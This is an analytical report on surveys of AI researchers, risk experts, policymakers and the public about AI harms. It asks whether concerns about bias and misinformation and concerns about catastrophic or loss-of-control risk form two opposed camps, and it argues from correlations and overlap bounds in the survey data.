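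The two groups differ over catastrophic risk and whether people can control AI. None of the nine statements mentions bias, misinformation, privacy or jobs. The only one about ethics is that some AIs might deserve moral consideration for their own sake. A majority (57%) agreed with it, and respondents' answers to it had little to do with their other beliefs. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool might care a lot about algorithmic bias or not at all. The results cannot show which is more common, so they do not support any version of the two-camp claim.

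A few respondents brought up ethics concerns anyway. Asked about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one sounded like the stereotypical ethics researcher, writing that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that build up, such as fake news and rising inequality. This respondent saw ethics concerns as a route to catastrophe, and on that view the two camps have little to disagree about.

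Even on catastrophe, the groups are less separate than their names suggest. Field's network groups statements, not people, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% of respondents, nearly half of those who thought the risks overstated, must have agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to opposite groups. These answers are consistent, since a risk can be both real and exaggerated. A single scale from unconcerned to very concerned would explain the network about as well as two distinct worldviews.

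Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. A third had never heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values, or had heard only the name. People who knew more tended to worry more. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

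Field infers that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlations are modest (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated). The causation could easily run the other way, because people who already fear a catastrophe have more reason to read about it. The few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and worry a great deal, would also strengthen the correlation.

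Field's own experiment provides little support for the inference. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Years of exposure might have more effect than a few minutes of reading.

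### Scientists who expect both harm and benefit

The stereotypical ethics researcher worries about social harms and thinks the excitement about AI is unjustified. Data from *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) can show whether those attitudes go together. In March and April 2022, Bao invited 29,655 researchers at American institutions who had written AI-related papers to take a survey, and 2,352 (8%) completed at least 80% of it.

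Respondents rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). The five harmful ones were:

- worsening inequality in society
- giving some people too much power
- threatening personal liberties
- displacing workers by automating their jobs
- changing what it means to be human

Most of these are ethics concerns, and none is about catastrophe or loss of control. The benefits included a stronger economy, better health and improved national security. Bao excluded one harm (changing what it means to be human) and one benefit (less bias in human decisions) from the main analysis because neither fit neatly with the other items of its kind.

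Bao then sorted the scientists into groups with latent class analysis. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard sorted the scientists into latent profiles and compared them with the public. The table combines the dissertation's results with the article's, as O'Donovan and colleagues report them.

| View of AI | Scientists (2022 dissertation) | Scientists (2025 article) | Public (2025 article) |
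|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 41% | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive: high benefits, low risks | 23% | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical: high risks, low benefits | 21% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous: middling on both | 9% | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent: low on both | 6% | 0.2% | 3.1% |

In both analyses, the ambivalent group is the largest, with about 41% of scientists. They think AI is likely to do both serious social harm and a great deal of good. They outnumber the sceptics, who fit the ethics stereotype better, by about two to one in the dissertation and more than four to one in the article. Scientists' ratings of the benefits accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their ratings of the risks, so a scientist's excitement about AI is almost no help in predicting whether they worry about inequality or lost jobs.

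The smaller groups are less stable. Both analyses used the same survey, but the sceptical share fell by more than half from the first to the second, and the ambiguous share tripled. The boundaries between groups depend partly on the statistical model, so even if a model produced an ethics group and a safety group, that would not by itself show that two camps exist.

The public differs from the scientists mainly in seeing fewer benefits. The dissertation compared the scientists' answers with a 2020 survey of 2,700 American adults by Bao, Krause and colleagues, reported in *Whose AI?*. Scientists and the public gave nearly the same average ratings to concentrated power (5.2 and 5.1 out of 7), threats to liberty (4.6 for both) and job displacement (5.0 and 5.1). Scientists averaged 5.2 on whether AI would strengthen the economy, while the public averaged 3.7. Attitudes may have shifted in the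 two years between the surveys, but it would take a large shift to close the gap on the economy.

The scientists who worried about one social harm usually worried about others. Bao separately asked how concerned they were, from 1 to 5, that AI would worsen discrimination. For discrimination by race or ethnicity, the sceptics averaged 3.89 and the ambivalent 3.29, while the positive and indifferent groups, who saw less risk in general, averaged about 2.4. The pattern was much the same for gender, religion, age and income.

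The questionnaire item closest to a safety question was a statement that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its "unknown risks". The sceptics, who worried most about discrimination, agreed with it least, averaging 1.83 out of 5, compared with 2.70 in the positive group. "Unknown risks" could mean anything from a market crash to human extinction, so this is only very weak evidence that ethics and safety concerns rise together among these scientists.

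## Surveys that make experts choose their main worry

The surveys discussed so far let researchers express as many worries as they had. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked for only one: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of those who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. Someone who worries about extinction could still name a greater worry, so the answers don't support some readers' conclusion that hardly anyone in the field worries about it.

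### What the researchers named

O'Donovan and colleagues found their respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They chose it partly because people in companies and government also use it. They identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516, offering no payment. Some of the authors were scientists in other fields who apply AI tools, or social scientists who study them.

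The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The final dataset includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and a quarter worked in the United States. The survey was only in English. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people who like answering such questions were more likely to take part.

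The team published a first report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and then a paper in March 2026 on what researchers worry about. For the paper, they read 3,718 answers to the open question and gave each up to three codes from a list of about fifty. The table shows some of the topics, sorted by this report's rules for ethics and safety concerns.

| Main worry | Share of answers | Kind of concern |
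|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Neither |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Neither |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | Ethics |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Ethics |
| Hype | 5.1% | Neither |
| Bias | 4.5% | Ethics |
| Privacy | 4.0% | Ethics |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Safety |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Neither |
| Inequality | 3.8% | Ethics |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Safety |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Safety |
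| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% | Safety |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Safety |

The topic shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer received about 1.4 codes, and at least 18% of answers received more than one. Evidently a fair number of people who were asked for one worry gave two, or one that fitted two categories.

The two most common worries are also among the vaguest. Karanam, who read thousands of these answers as the main coder, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who wrote about misuse gave a specific example. One respondent called AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands", which could refer to a phone scam or an engineered virus. About a fifth of the answers therefore cannot be assigned to either camp.

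### Do only 3% of AI researchers worry about extinction?

Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) shows the popular misreading. Its headline omits the words "top concern", which changes the meaning of the question, but the line below it accurately says that almost nobody ranked existential risk as their top concern. Karanam's subtitle ("Our survey suggests not") makes a similar mistake, although the article later says that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

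The same respondents also answered a question with no such limit, in which they ticked from a list the ways AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% an increase in cybercrime. Yet in the open question only 8.8% named misinformation and 4.0% named privacy. The 3.4% figure for extinction therefore should not be read as the share of researchers who worry about it. By that reading, only 4% would worry about privacy, although 65% ticked a privacy harm on the list.

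Ticking a box takes no effort, so 77% may overstate how many people are seriously worried about misinformation. That is still fairly close to the 86% of AI Impacts' respondents who rated false information a substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys recruited differently, but their results agree fairly well when people can express more than one worry.

Readers can't work out from the list how many respondents would have ticked extinction, because the ratio of ticks to first choices varies between worries. It is about nine for misinformation and about sixteen for privacy. The rating surveys are a better guide. Over 30% of AI Impacts' respondents had substantial or extreme concern about a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and 77% of Field's much smaller sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

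The 3.4% also leaves out people who expressed related fears in other words. O'Donovan and colleagues coded alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears separately. Together with existential risk, these come to 12.0% if no answer received more than one of the five codes, or 4.0% if the codes overlapped as much as possible. The true share is probably closer to 12.0%. They report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and those four shares add up to 26.8%, so few answers received more than one code even when the codes were closely related.

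Still, 12.0% is an upper limit for these five codes, and some of the answers under them may have had little to do with catastrophe. The team's example for "advanced AI" is "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which expresses little alarm. But some people who wrote about malicious use may have been thinking of mass-casualty weapons.

Karanam points out that existential risk did not make the top ten, but rankings like this depend on how finely a coder divides the topics. If the safety codes were merged, they would total 12.0% and rank first in the table, ahead of malicious use. A fair comparison would also merge the ethics codes (misinformation, jobs, bias, privacy and inequality), which together total as much as 28.2%. Ethics concerns are then probably the main worry more than twice as often as safety concerns, a much smaller gap than existential risk's absence from the top ten suggests.

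A better argument for taking the 3.4% seriously is that the question was open-ended, so people wrote whatever was on their minds. We might expect someone who believed the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey, a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, to mention it before fake news. Perhaps many people gave AI Impacts a number only because they were asked for one, and don't otherwise think about it. Or perhaps they believe their estimates but think the danger is far off, or the wider range of scientists on arXiv would have given lower ones. Either way, the UCL result is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, but the team did not ask whether they dismiss the risk.

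O'Donovan and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who use it to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control. But 51% of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI or give a date, so some of the 51% may have been thinking of something modest or centuries away. Even so, it is odd to conclude that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology when half of those surveyed expect AGI.

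A few answers do fit the stereotype of the ethics researcher. One person who worried about malicious use wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and described how people exploit much less capable systems. Others complained about hype and science fiction. But these respondents volunteered their scepticism, and the question gave everyone else no reason to say whether they shared it.

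The answers are also more than two years old. Tech Brew notes that the team collected them before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the UCL survey, four in ten had opposed developing AI as quickly as possible. The two questions are too different to show a trend, and people can want a slowdown for many reasons, but repeating the open question might well produce a higher figure than 3.4%.

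### Who names which worry

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). O'Donovan and colleagues had expected a difference like this because earlier work in feminist sociology suggests that researchers from marginalised groups tend to have different priorities. But in Michael and colleagues' survey of language researchers, women were more likely than average to find an AI catastrophe plausible, so the difference doesn't show that these women care less about catastrophe.

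The more interesting comparison is between people who think AGI is inevitable and people who don't.

| Named as main worry | AGI is inevitable | AGI is not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% | 1% |
| Privacy | 5% | 2% |
| Hype | 2% | 10% |

The first and last rows are unsurprising, since people who doubt that AGI is coming have less reason to fear it and more reason to be tired of hearing about it. The privacy row is harder to reconcile with the idea that experts fall into two camps. If believers in AGI neglected present harms, they should name privacy less often than the sceptics do, especially when they can choose only one answer.

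The survey's format could explain only a small part of this gap. The sceptics gave 10% of their answers to hype, which left less room for everything else. If the believers had named hype as often, and their other answers had shrunk in proportion, their privacy figure would have fallen from 5% to about 4.6%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The team compared groups on five variables and about fifty codes, so a few differences should look significant by luck, but the p-value for privacy is 0.00002, low enough to remain significant after correcting for 250 comparisons.

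The believers named existential risk most often, but they were also much more likely than other respondents to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who named existential risk may not be the same people who wanted fast development.

Where people work seems to matter less. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in academia and industry. Researchers in companies were somewhat more likely to name hype (7% versus 4%) and jobs (9% versus 7%). Almost none named the environment, compared with 2% of researchers in universities and research organisations.

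### Why a single choice always looks like a trade-off

The question asked for only one worry, so people who named misinformation could not also name existential risk. The resulting negative correlation between the two answers is not evidence of a trade-off between the worries.

If each person can pick only one item, nobody can pick both, and the overlap is zero. Putting zero into the earlier formula that links overlap to correlation, and writing p_i and p_j for the shares who pick items i and j, gives:

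r = −√(p_i p_j / ((1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)))

When experts can choose only one main worry, the correlation between choosing misinformation and choosing existential risk depends only on the share who chose each. Here 8.8% chose misinformation and 3.4% chose existential risk, so r is about −0.06. It would be the same whether all those who chose misinformation were also very worried about extinction or all of them dismissed the risk.

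The size of the correlation is as uninformative as its sign, because it depends mainly on the number of options. If the options are equally popular, the correlation is −0.5 with three options, −0.25 with five and −0.02 with fifty. With two options it is exactly −1, however the votes divide, so a poll that makes the public choose between present harms and future catastrophe will show a perfect negative correlation in any population. The −0.06 in the UCL data could mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the two worries are almost unrelated.

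The correlation could be higher than −0.06, which is the lowest possible value, because O'Donovan and colleagues allowed up to three codes per answer. If everyone who named existential risk had also mentioned misinformation, it would be about +0.60. They do not report which codes appeared together. Counting the answers that received both codes would be worthwhile, but it would still understate the overlap, since people who held both worries and followed the instructions wrote down only one.

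Forced choices are better suited to testing the version of the two-camp claim that says the camps have different priorities. In the UCL answers, ethics concerns came ahead of safety concerns, but priorities were widely scattered. At least 60% of answers received none of the five safety codes or the five main ethics codes. A wider definition of ethics that included concerns such as deskilling and environmental damage would lower that figure, but a large share of answers would still name something outside the argument between the camps, such as hype, poor performance or the public's misunderstanding of AI. The answers don't show how strongly anyone preferred their first worry to their second.

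### Experts who could choose three

The more recent *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) restricted experts' answers slightly less. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk to qualify.

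This panel fills a gap in AI Impacts' sample, which did not recruit from the main AI ethics conferences. Of the 272 panelists, 100 claimed expertise in unfair discrimination and 125 in AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. But everyone on the panel works on AI risk and some nominated themselves, so they are probably more worried overall than AI researchers in general.

Saeri and colleagues listed 24 risks and asked experts two kinds of question about them. To rate a risk's severity, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, because Saeri and colleagues think generalists don't know enough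 to tell 24 technical risks apart. The number of experts rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

If governments and companies carry on as they are, these specialists expect dangerous capabilities (such as AI that can deceive people or help to design weapons) to be about as severe as false information, with average ratings of 3.49 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5. The two camps may agree, but the averages could also be this close if they disagreed completely. Ethics specialists might have rated only false information and safety specialists only dangerous capabilities, with each group giving its own risk a high score. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own areas. But the average expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 risks, so few can have specialized in just one.

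For the other question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. The researchers did not ask for a full ranking because pilot testers found it artificial to rank risks beyond the first few.

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Mostly safety |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | Neither |
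| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Ethics |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | Ethics |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Safety |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the most popular choice received only about twice what chance would give. Two camps that each agreed on their main worry would have produced higher percentages for the top risks. Camps that spread their votes over several related risks might not have, so this is only modest evidence against the existence of camps.

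As in the UCL survey, experts who left a risk out of their top concerns did not necessarily think it was small. More than three quarters of the panel left dangerous capabilities out of their top three, yet the experts who rated the severity of this risk gave it, on average, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may pick risks outside their own field because those risks are prominent, or may care about things that the severity scale did not measure.

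The five-year limit probably led more experts to choose present harms, since anyone who feared losing control of AI in the 2040s had good reason to choose something else. One participant chose biased decisions, scams and misinformation because "these risks don't depend on speculative breakthroughs". A stereotypical ethics researcher would reason similarly, but the question was about the near future, so the answer may be weak evidence of what this participant expects later.

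Because experts could choose three risks, their responses can show who chose both an ethics concern and a safety concern. Saeri and colleagues do not report this, but anyone could count it from their public data. For weapons and disinformation, the right benchmark is closer to 4% of experts than to the 5.9% expected if the two choices were independent. Each choice uses up one of three places, which makes every pair rarer. Someone drawing three of 24 risks at random gets a given pair about 30% less often than independence implies. Only a figure clearly below 4% would suggest that experts who worry about one of these risks tend not to choose the other.

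## What surveys of policymakers show

The distraction hypothesis is partly about policymakers, because talk of extinction would crowd out action on bias, surveillance and lost jobs largely by taking up their attention. Pollsters have surveyed policymakers much less often than they have researchers or the public, and have usually asked them about AI risks in general or about who should regulate AI.

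### What local officials expect

The most detailed survey is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which reports answers from 524 elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months before and after ChatGPT's release. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials, drew both samples at random from its list of people elected to govern counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. Of the respondents, 57% were Republicans and 36% Democrats. The paper does not report a response rate.

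The officials said whether AI would increase or decrease various things between 2025 and 2050. No question mentioned human extinction or loss of control. The closest question was about war between great powers, which would be a catastrophe but need not involve losing control of AI. It had the same format as the questions about surveillance and misinformation, so the overlap formula can be applied to it. The third column gives the smallest overlap possible given the totals.

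| Expected effect of AI, 2025–2050 | Officials who expect it | Smallest possible share among those who expect a higher risk of great power war | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% | 70% | Ethics |
| More misinformation | 69% | 45% | Ethics |
| Worse data security | 64% | 36% | Ethics |
| More political polarization | 59% | 27% | Neither |
| Higher probability of great power war | 56% | – | Closest to safety |
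| Weaker US democracy | 53% | 16% | Neither |
| Worse mental health | 49% | 9% | Neither |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% | 7% | Ethics |

At least 70% of the officials who thought AI would make a great war more likely also expected more surveillance. For jobs, the minimum is close to zero. These minimums could be off by several points because each official saw only a random selection of the questions. The totals are even less useful for bias and discrimination, because 21% of officials answered "I don't know" and 28% were neutral, so at most 51% expected AI to make it worse.

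The table shows what officials expect, which may differ from what worries them. Someone who thinks AI will make a great power war more likely may mean that the probability will rise from 1% to 2%. Some officials who expect more surveillance may welcome it. Although 83% expected surveillance to grow, more officials opposed a ban on facial recognition by law enforcement than supported one.

Hatz and colleagues do not publish correlations between individual questions, and there seems to be no published correlation between an ethics concern and a safety concern for any group of officials. Several hundred people answered both the surveillance question and the war question, enough to calculate the correlation between their answers.

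Their regressions show a slight sign of a trade-off. Better-educated officials were more likely to expect surveillance to rise and less likely to expect a higher risk of war. The predicted gap between an official who stopped at high school and one with a graduate degree is about half a point on the five-point scale for surveillance and a third of a point, in the opposite direction, for war. This is too small to create two camps, since by itself it would lower the correlation between the two answers by only about 0.02. Party made no significant difference to either answer.

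Officials' expectations also changed little between the waves, and none of the changes was significant in the main analysis. The second wave began about two months after the pause letter, when the possibility of losing control of AI was suddenly in the news. If that publicity had persuaded officials that present harms were unimportant, fewer of them might have expected AI to increase surveillance or destroy jobs. The lack of significant change is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, since the two waves questioned different people, the survey could have missed a small change, and officials can expect a harm as much as before while paying less attention to it.

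Many of the answers were probably not firmly held. Among the officials, 54% said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

### Do supporters of one kind of rule support the other?

Hatz and colleagues also asked whether particular federal policies would benefit the country. Large majorities favoured stricter data privacy rules (80%) and retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%). Smaller majorities wanted stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions (55%) and bias audits of AI used in employment decisions (52%).

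The closest thing to a safety policy was regulation to ensure that deployed systems are "safe, robust, and fair", which 72% supported. This wording combines both camps' demands, so an official who cares only about biased hiring has as good a reason to agree with it as one who fears a runaway AI. At least 24% of officials must have supported both this policy and bias audits, which is nearly half of those who supported the audits, but they may have supported both only because they wanted fairness.

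Party affiliation is a better clue to how support for different rules is related. In 2022 Democrats averaged about 0.8 points higher than Republicans on the five-point scale for bias audits, and about 0.6 points higher for safe, robust and fair systems. They also favored regulating AI in general more than Republicans did, so support for all these rules varies with party in the same direction. This probably reflects attitudes to government more than fear of any particular harm, because the two parties differed much less in what they expected AI to do than in their views on policy. Support for data privacy rules did not differ significantly by party.

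Each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, so about 100 people will have answered any given pair. A correlation based on so few people has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.2. Even if the survey had included a question purely about safety, it could have detected only a fairly strong tendency to support one kind of rule and reject the other.

Across both waves, 64% of officials agreed that the government should regulate AI and 16% disagreed. Support rose significantly between 2022 and 2023, and a majority of Republicans were in favour by the second wave. Hatz and colleagues describe the increase as much larger among Republicans, but in their regression the growth in support did not differ statistically significantly between the parties. Officials seem to have become more willing to regulate AI even though their expectations of harm barely changed.

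The survey's questions understate fear of extinction, even though the project received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on existential risk.

### State legislators and the word "bias"

State legislators have more power over AI than local officials do, but they are harder to survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Replies came from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

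One question made respondents choose between saying that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks fairly easy to address, and saying that those risks are a major concern which innovators should take more seriously. Of the respondents, 73% chose the second answer, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The choice was between risk and innovation, so a legislator who feared both bias and catastrophe could pick that answer without ranking the two fears. Only about 43 Democrats took part, so the true gap between the parties could easily be 20 points.

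Almost all respondents (96%) agreed that AI should be managed carefully, which doesn't commit them to any particular policy. When Jacobson and colleagues asked about specific laws, 64% said they would support privacy legislation and 45% would require companies to assess the risks of certain products. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, as opposed to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

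Jacobson and colleagues then studied four episodes in which states passed laws on AI. These show that legislators who share a concern about "ethical risks" can disagree once a bill specifies those risks. A 2019 Idaho bill originally required proof that courts' pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, were free of bias. Some legislators denied that the tools were biased. The legislature passed the bill unanimously after the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept only the demand for transparency. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.

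A lawyer representing Idaho's criminal defence attorneys opposed the original bill, saying that the existing bail system already treated poor defendants unfairly and that this mattered more than "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms. Ethics researchers similarly complain that talk of extinction puts a speculative harm ahead of existing ones, but the lawyer was describing algorithmic bias as the speculative harm.

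Some evidence about individual legislators comes from Colorado, where the legislature split along party lines in 2021 over a bill on discrimination by AI in insurance. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition passed with votes from both parties, including votes from some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Both bills addressed ethics concerns as defined here, but the same people treated them differently. Racial discrimination was the main subject of the insurance debate and one of several subjects in the facial recognition debate. For these politicians, the important division was between one ethics concern and another.

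All four episodes date from 2019 to 2022, and Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, which leaves out disputes that killed a bill. They expect partisanship to grow as AI policy matures.

Newer polls of state legislators are small. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous March 2026 poll that 40 of Ohio's 132 legislators answered. That response rate is far higher than 2%, perhaps because the poll is a regular one with only a few questions on each subject. Most respondents used AI in their legislative work, and there was little agreement about how to regulate it or who should.

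### Congress and Westminster

In Washington, pollsters mostly question staff. In Punchbowl News' poll *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 63% of senior aides said it was important to the member they worked for that Congress prioritise legislation to reduce the potential risks of AI (71% of those working for Democrats and 55% of those working for Republicans). The poll seems to date from about 2023, judging by the bills it lists. Only 13% of the aides expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year.

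An aide may know how a member plans to vote but little about the member's private fears, and has an obvious reason to repeat the official position. "Potential risks" could also mean anything from deepfakes to extinction. The 63% therefore cannot be counted as worried about bias or as worried about catastrophe, and it does not set a minimum for how many members worry about both.

The samples are also small. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) covers 85 senior staff, 41 of them Democrats. Even if the staff had been chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 11 points for the full group and 15 for the Democrats. Three quarters of the staff were concerned that layoffs at America's largest companies would continue and spread (95% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans), but the question did not mention AI, so this should not be counted as concern about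 automation.

Another series of polls covers who congressional aides think should regulate AI. *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, published by HillFaith, a Christian ministry to congressional staff, reports that 86% said government rather than private industry. That figure is a simple average of 77% for Republican offices and 96% for Democratic ones, so it would be the true total only if equal numbers of each had replied. In a later poll from the same series, summarised in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. Neither result shows which harms the aides want the rules to prevent.

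In Britain, YouGov has repeatedly polled politicians themselves, questioning samples of more than 100 of the 650 members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 44% of MPs were optimistic about AI, while 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 67% were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. In another of the polls, reported in Carter's *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs thought existing regulators had the necessary expertise.

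Appraise's members work on AI policy, so they may benefit from headlines about MPs who don't understand AI and regulators who can't cope with it. YouGov's sampling protects against a slanted choice of respondents, but the questions could still have been chosen to produce such headlines. The MPs' discomfort with AI-generated content is an ethics concern, and it fits the high ratings that AI researchers gave to false information. Researchers would have to ask the same MPs about catastrophe to learn whether the uncomfortable 67% are more or less afraid of losing control of AI than their colleagues.

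National security officials have been asked questions much closer to the safety camp's interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes a seventy-question survey. Many of the respondents were serving in the US government. Most respondents expected systems resembling AGI within a few years, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, soon afterwards. But as the UCL survey showed, people can expect AGI without fearing it.

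Members of Congress sometimes raise both kinds of harm in public. Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) recounts a House subcommittee's discussion that April. One member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. A third raised an unusual version of the fear of losing control of AI, that a system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it had decided that doing so was immoral. Each worry came from a different member, so the discussion shows that both kinds of concern can exist within one committee, but not whether any one politician holds both.

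## Polls that ask the public about several AI harms

Pollsters survey the public about AI far more often than they survey politicians, and they often ask the same respondents about both present harms and extinction. In the American polls from 2026, most people worry about nearly every present harm they are asked about. The share worried about human extinction ranges from about two fifths to nearly three quarters, depending largely on how the question is worded.

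### How many Americans must hold both worries

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 2,177 adult US citizens about the effects of technology. Of these, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, and 41% were concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race.

These totals are close to the invented 80% and 40% used earlier, and the same reasoning applies. Only 16% of respondents were not concerned about misinformation, so at most 16% can fear extinction but not misinformation. At least 84 + 41 − 100 = 25% must worry about both, which is about three in five of those who fear extinction. Between 43% and 59% of the sample worry about misinformation but not extinction. The poll therefore rules out a large safety camp that doesn't care about misinformation, but not a large ethics camp that doesn't worry about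 extinction.

Because the questions were about technology in general, some respondents may have had nuclear weapons in mind. A month later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about AI itself, and 45% were concerned that it will end the human race. That is higher than the figure for technology in general, though it should be lower, because anyone who worries that AI will end the human race should also worry that *a technology* will. The difference is small enough to be chance, but naming AI may also have made extinction easier to picture, as mentioning loss of control seems to have done for AI Impacts' respondents.

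The table shows some of the fifteen other harms in the AI poll. The third column gives the smallest possible share of people worried about extinction who also worry about the harm in that row.

| Possible result of AI | Very or somewhat concerned | Smallest possible share among those concerned about extinction | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 81% | 58% | Ethics |
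| Erosion of personal privacy | 81% | 58% | Ethics |
| Decline of human oversight in decision-making | 80% | 56% | Closest to safety |
| Replacement of human jobs | 76% | 47% | Ethics |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 74% | 42% | Neither |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 72% | 38% | Neither |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 65% | 22% | Ethics |
| End of the human race | 45% | – | Safety |

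Each respondent rated a random ten of the fifteen harms, so the minimums could be off by several points.

Bias has the lowest total concern of the fifteen harms, so the totals give only a weak lower bound on how many people worry about both bias and extinction. However, 19% of respondents were unsure about bias, and only 16% said they were not very or not at all concerned. A safety camp that dismisses bias can therefore make up at most 16% of the public. By the same method, an ethics camp that worries about bias and dismisses extinction could make up between 2% and 38%.

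The results depend heavily on whether a decline in human oversight counts as a safety concern. Such a decline might mean a bank letting software refuse loans, or people losing control of AI altogether. If it counts, the public worries about safety almost exactly as much as about deepfakes, and at least 45% of Americans worry about both safety and bias.

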